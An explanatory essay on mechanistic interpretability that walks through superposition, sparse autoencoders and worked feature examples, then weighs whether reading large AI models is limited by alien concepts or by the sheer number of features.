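# Alien concepts or too many features? What limits our ability to read large AI models

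## What does it mean to read a large language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word or fragment of a word (token) in a text. It passes the preceding tokens through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Engineers write the training procedure, but training on an enormous amount of text sets the billions of numbers the model uses to make predictions. So the people who build a model can look up every number in it and still be unable to explain why it gave one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's answers by studying its internal workings. Reading a model, in this sense, means identifying some part of its internal activity and correctly describing in words what that part represents.

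Developers want to read models mainly because they can learn only so much from watching behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Deception is especially hard to test for, since a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence about it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted something like an MRI scan for models that could detect, before release, a tendency to lie or seek power. Reading models also has more routine uses. A lender that is legally required to explain a mortgage decision, for example, can't use an opaque model to make it.

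### Activations, neurons and superposition

At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a large model, the list has thousands of numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Later layers work from these lists, so if the model has detected that a passage is in French or that a line of code contains a bug, the activations must contain that information.

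The obvious place to look is the single neuron, which is one position in the list. (Researchers use the word only for layers where the network treats each position separately, so that the positions mean something on their own.) If each neuron stood for one thing, reading a model would be a long but simple job of labelling. Some neurons in image models do, such as those that detect curves, but they seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. We have no word for that combination and probably don't need one. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

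The usual explanation treats the feature, rather than the neuron, as the basic unit. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for one thing the model represents. A direction can involve many neurons. In older work on word representations, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if gender were a direction. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If a thousand neurons carry many thousands of features, each neuron has to take part in many of them, so it looks incoherent when studied alone.

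*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in networks small enough to draw. One network had to represent five features of differing importance in only two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

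Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A network can filter out small false readings, and rare features seldom occur together, so their false readings seldom add up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds that frequent features may need cleaner directions of their own.

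Fitting more features than neurons into a layer is easier in a real model than in the toy example, because real layers have many more dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) ranks four quantities, each far smaller than the next: the features active at any moment, the neurons, all the features, and the possible patterns of active features.

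Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove it, because training can produce one without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two situations.

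The idea that features are directions also has exceptions. Researchers have found some representations that don't lie along a single straight line, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings. Most work on reading models has still relied on it so far, because directions are easy to measure and manipulate.

### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

The standard tool for separating overlapping features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. The list is called the dictionary, and the number of features in it is the dictionary's width. The dictionary has more features than an activation has numbers, so many different sets of feature strengths would fit the same activation. Requiring all but a few of the strengths to be zero makes the task feasible.

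The first step is encoding. Call the activation *x*. For each entry *i* in the dictionary, the autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, adds an offset, and sets the result to zero if it is negative:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The result $f_i$ is the strength of feature *i*. After training, nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of dictionaries with millions of entries.

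Next comes rebuilding. Each entry has a direction $d_i$, and the autoencoder adds up the active directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant *b*:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The rebuilt activation never quite matches the original. The part that the dictionary's features fail to reproduce, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error.

Training then adjusts the weights, offsets and directions, over a very large number of activations (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion), so as to make this quantity small on average:

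$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the total feature strength. A fixed penalty per active feature would be more natural, but it doesn't change when a strength moves slightly up or down, so it gives the training procedure no slope to follow. The formula also needs each direction to have length one. Otherwise, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

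Nowhere in this procedure does anyone supply concepts. The dictionary comes out as a list of nameless directions, and the naming happens afterwards.

An invented example with an activation of only four numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model has reached the last word of "Fog hid the Golden Gate Bridge", and its activation there is (4.1, 4.0, 2.2, 1.1). Suppose also that three dictionary entries are active and that researchers have already named them. The example omits the constant *b*.

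| Part | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 5 | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (4.0, 3.0, 0, 0) |
| Fog | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| Past-tense narration | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Rebuilt activation | | | (4.0, 4.2, 2.2, 0.8) |
| Reconstruction error | | | (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.3) |
| Original activation | | | (4.1, 4.0, 2.2, 1.1) |

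The bridge and fog features both contribute to the second number in the activation, 4.0, so this number, like a polysemantic neuron, doesn't correspond to a single feature.

The squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14, and the strengths add up to 8, so with λ at 1 the loss is 8.14. Suppose the dictionary had a fourth entry pointing exactly along the error. Switching it on at a strength of about 0.37 would remove the 0.14 of error but add 0.37 to the penalty, so the loss is lower without it. Some of what stays in the error term may therefore be meaningful but too faint for the reduction in error to outweigh the penalty. The error term can be large in practice. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

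The penalty also pushes the strengths of features that are present below their proper values. Newer designs avoid this. One common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each token, with *k* typically between 32 and 150.

### Reading one feature by hand

To work out what an unlabeled direction represents, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active and forms a guess from what they share. The guess must then pass two tests. The direction should be active on texts that fit the guess and inactive on others, and changing its activity should change the model's output as the guess predicts.

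Bricken and colleagues did this about as thoroughly as anyone has, for a feature in their small model that seemed to stand for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but such tokens made up 81% of those on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at activation strengths above 5, so the label fits strong activations much better than weak ones. The feature was also inactive on several instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

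The researchers then set the feature to zero, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model's continuations changed to match the feature's label. The closest single neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

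Arabic script is an easy case because a computer can check for it. A feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet shows how a guess can change as researchers look at more examples. The feature was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short piece of Python. It was also active on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python, but it was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a feature for typos in general. Because it was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, the researchers concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code. When they forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced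 without the bug.

The sum above makes it simple to force a value in this way. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into its rebuilt part and its error, changed the strength of one feature, left the error unchanged, and ran the remaining layers on the result. In the invented example, raising the bridge feature from 5 to 50 turns the activation into (40.1, 31.0, 2.2, 1.1). When they set the real Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

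Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations with the text, since a feature could reliably track some property of the text without affecting anything the model does. But Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its natural range to get an interesting effect, and at a hundred times the feature's maximum, the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely. A feature's effect at ten times its normal maximum is fairly indirect evidence of what it ordinarily does. The researchers also had trouble measuring how often a feature stays inactive when its supposed concept is present, which gets harder as the concept becomes more abstract.

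All of this is slow, so researchers now often have a language model propose and test the labels. Some recent tools don't use a dictionary at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one that uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a passage of English, and the second has to rebuild the activation from that passage.

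### Two ways the reading could fail

The alien-concept problem is the worry that people will be unable to understand important features even when they study them one at a time. The volume problem is the worry that people could understand any feature they studied, but that there are too many features and interactions to take in. The first problem is like a book in an undeciphered script, which is unreadable however short it is, while the second is like a library in the reader's own language that is too large for anyone to finish.

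Both worries date back to the early work on features. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property of the input that humans can understand, but noted that AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical structure that nobody understands at first. Templeton and colleagues expected the "sheer number of features and circuits" (circuits are groups of features that work together) to remain a problem even if every technical flaw in their method were fixed.

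## What do the two worries claim, and how do they differ?

Both worries appear in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), an early summary of how Olah expected the task of reading models to change as they improve. Olah, who was leading an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, endorsed the summary in the comments.

The volume problem is that people may be able to understand any part of a network but have too much to read to get through it all. Olah compared reading a neural network to running a compiler backwards. A compiler turns code that a programmer can follow into machine instructions that hardly anyone can. Olah thought researchers could turn a network into faithful code that people understand, but that code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. A good systems programmer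 can follow any page of the kernel, but probably nobody has read all of it.

The length of the code depends partly on how faithful it has to be. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh suggested that a readable version is faithful if it can replace the network without loss of accuracy. By that standard, researchers may round off the network's numbers and delete those that make no difference, but not substitute a simplified sketch.

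### Olah's curve

The alien-concept problem appears in a graph that Olah liked to use, which plots how interpretable models are against how capable they are. The curve starts high, with simple models such as linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient anyone can read and adds up the results. It then falls because somewhat stronger models lack room to express the richer concepts they need and use confused ones instead. It rises again as models improve further. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected concepts to keep getting crisper until models reached roughly human level. After that the curve falls again, as models move to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

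Olah used "alien" in a fairly mild sense. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would sit on the curve, Olah guessed that it used abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could learn them, and he expected the downward slope to consist of useful abstractions that "take more and more effort to understand". Studying image models had already taught him a lot about telling dogs apart. Concepts like these are unfamiliar, meaning that people lack them but could learn them. In the stricter sense, an alien concept is one that nobody can in practice translate into human terms. Olah's curve would have to fall a long way before models used concepts of that kind.

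Hubinger himself thought the second fall in interpretability came from assuming an unaided human reader, not from the models. He thought that with an "amplified" reader, meaning a person working with AI assistance, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

The evidence for the curve was thin. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, pointed out that it rested on image classifiers whose concepts *seemed* close to human ones. When researchers searched widely for the images that most activated a neuron, they often got bizarre, unrecognizable pictures, which suggested that they had misunderstood the neuron. Filan also distinguished between concepts that are easy to understand and concepts that are easy to find. People easily understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists can't recover most of them from the wiring of a brain.

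The curve also leaves out the length of the readout. It describes only the quality of a model's concepts, which could become crisper and much more numerous at the same time. The volume problem would then get worse over the same range where the curve rises.

### Yudkowsky's claim and Wentworth's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected alien concepts much sooner. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to think that advanced AI will be lethal, and items 25 to 33 cover the difficulties of reading models. In item 25, he argued that nobody knows what is going on inside the enormous tables of numbers that make up a model, and that a picture of where one layer directs its attention doesn't settle whether the model is planning to kill anyone. In item 33, he wrote that even if researchers could see past the numbers, what they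 found would be "very likely, incredibly alien" and wouldn't translate well into human thinking. His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that was far from superhuman, so he expected alien concepts well before the point where Olah's curve turns down.

He gave no argument for item 33 itself, but item 32 contains something like one. There he argues that words expose only the surface of human thought, so a model can't learn the thinking underneath by imitating text. If it becomes very good at predicting people anyway, it must have developed its own machinery for figuring them out. This is a decent reason to expect a model's *processes* to differ from ours, but a weaker reason to expect its *concepts* to differ, because the concepts people write with are very useful for predicting what they will write. The features for Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge also count against the strongest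 reading of item 33, though perhaps not by much if researchers' methods mostly find human-like concepts.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to one assumption, the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a compact summary that keeps the information needed for prediction. According to *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an explainer on Wentworth's idea, some abstractions are natural, meaning that many different kinds of mind should converge on them. Temperature is a plausible example, because it sums up the motion of countless molecules in one number that would help any mind predict when water will boil.

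If the hypothesis is roughly right, a strong AI will have counterparts for most human concepts, and researchers can hope to find them. Wentworth thought that if it fails badly, interpretability research will yield only weak correlations that break down in new situations, even with better tools. He gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right.

Yudkowsky took a more graded view than item 33 in the comments on Wentworth's post. He expected a fair amount of overlap in concepts for predicting the natural world, and wouldn't have been surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up. His example of a reflective concept was "easy to understand". A machine with nothing like effort might lack that concept and instead sort problems by how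 well each of seven kinds of method works on them.

But Yudkowsky described that replacement in a sentence of ordinary English, so a reader who found it in a model could learn it. That makes it a rather weak example of an alien concept. His claim about where the mismatches would fall is more worrying, because he counts human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) among the heavily reflective concepts, and safety researchers would particularly like to find those two.

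Wentworth answered about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" for its own purposes the way people do, but thought it might still have the human version of the concept to predict humans. If it does, a researcher could find the feature, label it correctly, and still wrongly assume that it plays the same part in the model's thinking as it does in ours, a mistake that neither worry quite covers.

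*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a fellowship paper from the University of Chicago, instead separates everyday perceptual concepts from theoretical ones. It argues that the final dip in Olah's curve is unlikely for perceptual concepts. Once a model can pick out dogs by the features people use, there may be no better way to do it, so further improvement needn't change the features it uses. The dip is more likely for theoretical concepts, because people keep replacing their own. We have changed our physics completely since the ancient Greeks, but have hardly changed our idea of a dog. The paper also predicts that models will coin special-purpose concepts for activities people have never thought about, much as the inventors of chess had to coin "pawn".

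Yudkowsky is fairly relaxed about physics and worried about reflection, while the Chicago paper raises concerns about physics. The two views are compatible if a superhuman physics keeps the concept of electrons and adds much that is new. But a researcher looking for alien concepts would look in different places depending on which view they followed.

### Unfamiliar or alien?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave the alien-concept problem its clearest definition. Let $C_M$ be the set of concepts that a machine understands and $C_H$ the set that its human reader understands. If every concept in $C_M$ is also in $C_H$, the reader can take in each of the machine's concepts directly. Otherwise there is a remainder, $C_M \setminus C_H$, the machine concepts that the reader doesn't have. Some of the remainder will yield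 to effort, translation or a good explanation. The alien concepts, $C_A$, are the part that won't:

$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

The remainder depends on the reader and shrinks as the reader learns. An example from Yudkowsky's list fits here, although he used it to argue that a superintelligence could beat people by methods they wouldn't understand. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had yet discovered. For that reader, the behaviour of a compressed gas is in $C_M \setminus C_H$, but it isn't in $C_A$, because they could learn the physics with a few years of teaching.

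Alien concepts matter only to the extent that they influence a model's behaviour. If a model had thousands of them but none had much influence, researchers could still explain nearly everything of interest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's central conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is therefore about what is important to behaviour. Its strong form holds that people can understand *everything* important to the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form holds only that they can understand *most* of it.

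Ayonrinde and Jaburi offered no argument that either form is true, and they left the definition of an explanatory complexity class to later work. They did claim that if even the weak form is false, attempts to explain models to people will fail, and researchers should think about doing something else.

Strong Explanatory Optimism allows for people's limited memory, attention and speed by granting them enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. These allowances suggest a practical test for telling the two worries apart. If researchers who are stuck on some part of a model would understand it given more time, better notes and many more colleagues of the same ability, they have a volume problem, perhaps with some unfamiliar concepts to learn. If they would still be stuck, the concept is alien to readers of that ability.

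A dictionary with millions of plain features, each as easy as Arabic script, passes the test. The work would be dull and expensive, but every new reader would shorten it. The thirteenth-century engineer also passes, although extra colleagues would help him less than a teacher or a long run of experiments. A case that clearly fails is much harder to construct. That difficulty isn't good evidence either way, because anyone who could describe an untranslatable concept in convincing detail would have partly translated it.

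The test is also hard to apply because "enough time" has no limit. Under strong Explanatory Optimism, a concept that would take a person ten thousand years to learn is within human understanding. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi define alien concepts as those that are "effectively" untranslatable, so this one is also alien, because no one could learn it in practice. Their paper doesn't resolve this conflict. For anyone trying to read an actual model before its release, a concept is out of reach if they can't learn it in the time they have.

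Their main analogy has a similar gap. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and they hope that minds might be universal in a similar way, each able to understand any other of the same class. But simulating something is easier than understanding it. A clerk with enough paper and time could carry out every calculation in a language model and produce its next word without learning anything about why the model produced that word. Nobody has proved that human minds are explanatorily universal, which would require showing that people can compress what a model does into something they can grasp.

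### Does counting prove that alien concepts exist?

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argued in *Xeno-Interpretability* that there are more distinctions a model could make internally than there are human descriptions, so some of those distinctions must be impossible to describe.

Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all activations that a layer could produce. A property, such as "the refusal feature is above 3", is any way of dividing these activations into those that have it and those that don't, so each property corresponds to a subset of $\mathcal{Z}$. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or code. There are only finitely many strings of each length, so someone could in principle write all the descriptions in one endless list, shortest first. The properties that have a description therefore also fit on a list.

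Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that no list can contain every subset of an infinite set. Take an endless sequence of activations $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and so on, and build a new property by going down the list of described ones. The new property includes $z_1$ if the first property on the list leaves it out, and leaves it out otherwise. It treats $z_2$ in the same way with respect to the second property, and so on. It then disagrees with every property on the list about at least one activation, so it has no description. Writing $\mathcal{D}$ for the properties with descriptions and $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$ for all of them,

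$$|\mathcal{D}| \le |\mathbb{N}| < |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

where $\mathbb{N}$ is the set of whole numbers.

The mathematics is correct, but it has very little to do with language models. The same reasoning applies to a mercury thermometer, which nobody thinks has alien concepts. If its reading can be any real number in some range, there are more sets of readings than finite descriptions, so humans cannot express some properties of the readings.

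The main limitation, which Pierucci and colleagues accept, is that their count covers *possible* properties. Most of these are arbitrary divisions of activation space that no model tracks. They call a structure a "representation" only if it reliably tracks something and affects what the model does, and they say that whether any representations lie beyond human concepts is an empirical question.

A trained model is finite, since its weights and the rules for running it fit in a file. Any distinction the model draws therefore has a finite description, which is the file plus an instruction such as "run this and see whether the feature is above 3". The properties that Cantor's argument puts out of reach have no finite description of any kind, so no model that runs on a real computer can use one. This means the gap in the count contains none of the concepts that the argument was meant to allow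 for.

Pierucci and colleagues also consider activations with finite precision, as on real hardware. If a layer has N possible states, it has $2^N$ possible properties, and each can be described, even if only by listing the states it includes. The difference between infinities therefore disappears. They think a "complexity gap" remains between the compact descriptions that scientists can use and the enormous ones that an arbitrary property would need.

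The properties that a model uses have far shorter descriptions than arbitrary properties of its activations. If an activation has 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, describing a single state takes up to 64,000 bits. There can be as many as $2^{64{,}000}$ states, a number with more than 19,000 digits, and describing an arbitrary property means giving a yes or a no for every one of them. By comparison, a model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each fits in 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes, and any distinction it draws can be described by that file plus an instruction, which is barely longer. That description is no use to a reader, who already had the file, so the useful question is how much shorter a description can get while a person can still follow it.

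The examples of possible alien representations that Pierucci and colleagues invented vary a good deal in this respect. One raises the probability that distant words share some feature of spelling, which is odd but, by their own account, completely describable. Another is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, a legal exception that changes the meaning of a rule, and a late branch in a program that changes its result. A human reader would call this "an expectation that is later revised" and be approximately right, but the model may be tracking something more exact. The label would then be incomplete, and what it misses could be a new concept that people could learn or just a long string of qualifications.

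### Where the two problems merge

That last possibility is where the line between the two problems begins to blur, and a smaller example shows why. Suppose that a model and its readers share 10,000 categories, say species of animal, and that a certain feature is active on exactly one of them. Saying which one takes $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13, bits. Now suppose that the feature is active on some arbitrary collection of species. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible collections, so saying which one takes 10,000 bits, or one yes-or-no answer per species. If readers know in advance how many species the feature covers, the number of bits is somewhat smaller:

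| Species the feature covers | Bits needed to say which |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 26 |
| 10 | 111 |
| 100 | 803 |
| 1,000 | 4,684 |
| Any number | 10,000 |

A cleverer code wouldn't help with most collections. There are fewer than $2^{9{,}990}$ descriptions shorter than 9,990 bits, so fewer than one collection in a thousand can have a description that saves more than ten bits.

Ten thousand bits is very little data for a computer, about as much as a paragraph of plain text. Readers would know every species on the list and could check every answer, but they couldn't hold 10,000 unrelated answers in mind, and they could say what the feature stands for only by reading the list aloud. The feature would meet the practical definition of an alien concept because the list is so long, even though nothing on it is strange.

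Wentworth already thought of alienness in terms of length. In his extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language is too long to fit in the AI. Reading a model requires translating in the opposite direction, but the same difficulty can arise. The discussion under his post includes a toy example of an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. People exist somewhere in its simulation, but it never thinks in terms of people. The example is meant to show a thoroughly alien way of thinking, yet a physicist could explain what each number in the simulation means. The simulation is unreadable because it contains so many numbers. Another commenter argued that an AI with much smaller prediction errors than ours would need a different picture of the world, either reasonably simple but different or very complex. Only the simple but different picture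 would be alien for reasons unrelated to the amount there is to read.

Training probably wouldn't often produce features as arbitrary as the list of species. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, models generalise by exploiting regularities in their data, and a regularity is something that allows a shorter description. An arbitrary list doesn't help a model with cases it hasn't seen. A model might memorise a few such lists, but the features that make it capable should have *some* compact description.

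However, the compact description may use concepts that people don't yet have. Suppose the feature covers 1,000 of the 10,000 species, and these are the mammals. A reader without the concept of a mammal would need a list of about 4,700 bits to describe the feature. Once someone explained that all these animals feed their young on milk, a phrase could replace the list. An unfamiliar concept similarly has a long description in the reader's present vocabulary and a short one after some learning. So a feature that seems to need an endless description may be alien through volume, or it may only be unfamiliar.

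Researchers who fail to find a short description can't conclude that none exists, because a well-known theorem about computation rules out any procedure that finds the shortest description of everything. A short description can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A concept would be alien in the fullest sense if it were compact in the model's terms but no amount of teaching could get it across to a person. Explanatory Optimism rules out such concepts, but nobody has yet shown whether they are possible.

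Extra readers are also less useful for a concept that is alien through volume than for an ordinary long dictionary. A thousand people can each label a thousand plain features, producing a million good labels. If the same people divide up the list of 10,000 species, each learns only ten answers, and nobody learns the concept. They could still combine their answers in a table to predict when the feature will be active, which might be enough for an alarm that goes off whenever the feature is on. But they couldn't use the table to predict whether the feature would be active for the 10,001st species.

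## How many features are there to read?

Nobody knows how many features a large model has. Researchers can only count the entries in the dictionaries they train, and two of the widest published dictionaries date from 2024. In May, Templeton and colleagues described three dictionaries of increasing width, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described one for a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4.

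Some entries are useless because they stop responding to anything during training. Both teams counted an entry as dead if it was never active over 10 million tokens.

| Model | Entries | Dead | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

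The OpenAI team kept most of its dictionary entries in use, partly by training the unused ones to account for some of the reconstruction error. Its dictionary has half as many entries in total as the largest one for Claude, but more in use.

Gao and colleagues tested how much the GPT-4 dictionary had captured by replacing the model's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions and running the remaining layers. The result predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that caused by setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing the layer damages the model so much that even a poor dictionary scores well.

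Widening the dictionary helps, but slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained, given its number of entries *n* and the number of features active at once. With 128 active features, the formula comes to roughly

$$\text{unexplained share} \approx 2.14\, n^{-0.221} + 0.177$$

This gives 28% for a million entries, 23% for 16 million and 20% for a billion, though the last figure is an extrapolation well beyond any dictionary they trained. The constant, 0.177, remains however wide the dictionary gets. They weren't sure at first that there should be such a constant, and suggested that the activations might contain noise or other structure that a sparse dictionary can't model. They also found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, so the leading models of 2026 presumably need wider ones than GPT-4 did.

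Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has. They thought the number they had found was probably orders of magnitude too low, even for the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take more computing power than training the model.

Much of the later work has covered more layers rather than making one dictionary wider. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 entries at three places in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The larger dictionaries have about 5.5 million entries in total across those 84 places, but any feature that persists from one layer to the next is counted several times.

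A cross-layer transcoder avoids some of this double counting, since each of its features can contribute to the output of several layers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2025 with 10 million entries for an 18-layer model. When its developers traced how the model got from input to output, 39% of the influence still passed through the reconstruction error, compared with 63% when they used a separate dictionary for each layer and the same total number of entries.

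### How common does a concept have to be?

Templeton and colleagues looked for features representing things that Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrably knew. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude describe what those features responded to. A person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. The researchers also counted how often the concept's name occurred in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

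Common concepts nearly always had a feature, while rare ones seldom did. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of dictionary entries in use. The largest dictionary had 12 million entries in use, so that frequency was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. All three dictionaries followed the same rule, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use.

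A plausible reason is that training minimises the average loss over all tokens. If two features each remove the same amount of error when they are active, one that is active once in a billion tokens reduces the average loss by a thousandth as much as one that is active once in a million. Training therefore assigns entries to common concepts first. Templeton and colleagues speculated that the exact rule reflects Zipf's law, a pattern in which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* times as frequent as the most common. A dictionary of *N* entries would then cover roughly the *N* most common concepts.

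Rare concepts also require more training text. The GPT-4 dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 for each entry. At that ratio, a billion entries would require 2.5 trillion tokens.

It isn't clear whether the rule requires a concept to be common in the dictionaries' training text or in Claude's, because the two were very similar. Also, a concept without its own feature may still be in the rebuilt activation. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

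Researchers who know which rare concepts they want can use a much smaller dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general dictionary of 16,384 entries for Google's Gemma-2b and trained it further on 13.9 million tokens that a search tool had picked out as similar to physics papers. The resulting features covered more of the rare words in physics than those of a dictionary given extra training on general text. They judged coverage by which words each feature made the model more likely to predict. This method is less useful for finding a danger that nobody has thought of, because there is no topic to search for.

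### The missing features

In July 2024, Olah listed missing features as one of five hurdles that remained after researchers' progress in untangling superposition. Another note in the same collection, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), explains why he thought so many were missing. The largest Claude dictionary, with 13 million features by his count, had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets crossed. Olah estimated that there were at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features. Applying that ratio to the whole dictionary gives at least 1.3 billion features.

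He compared these features to dark matter, which astronomers can't see directly but can detect by its influence. Features for memorised text might be another large group. He thought researchers might never find features below a certain frequency without much more efficient methods.

The coffee-shop argument works only if each shop has roughly one feature to itself. Claude might instead represent a shop by combining features for the neighbourhood, coffee and part of a name, and could then represent a hundred shops without a hundred more features. The hundredfold figure is a reasonable guess, but Claude's knowledge of the shops doesn't show that it is a minimum. Olah also thought rare features would matter less because they are seldom active. That is probably true for ordinary text, but developers worry about dangerous behaviour that occurs very rarely.

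If a dictionary is missing features, the reconstruction error should contain some trace of them. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, tried to predict the error from the original activation with a simple linear formula, which wouldn't work if the error were random noise. On dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, the formula accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, averaged over the numbers in the activation, and 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size.

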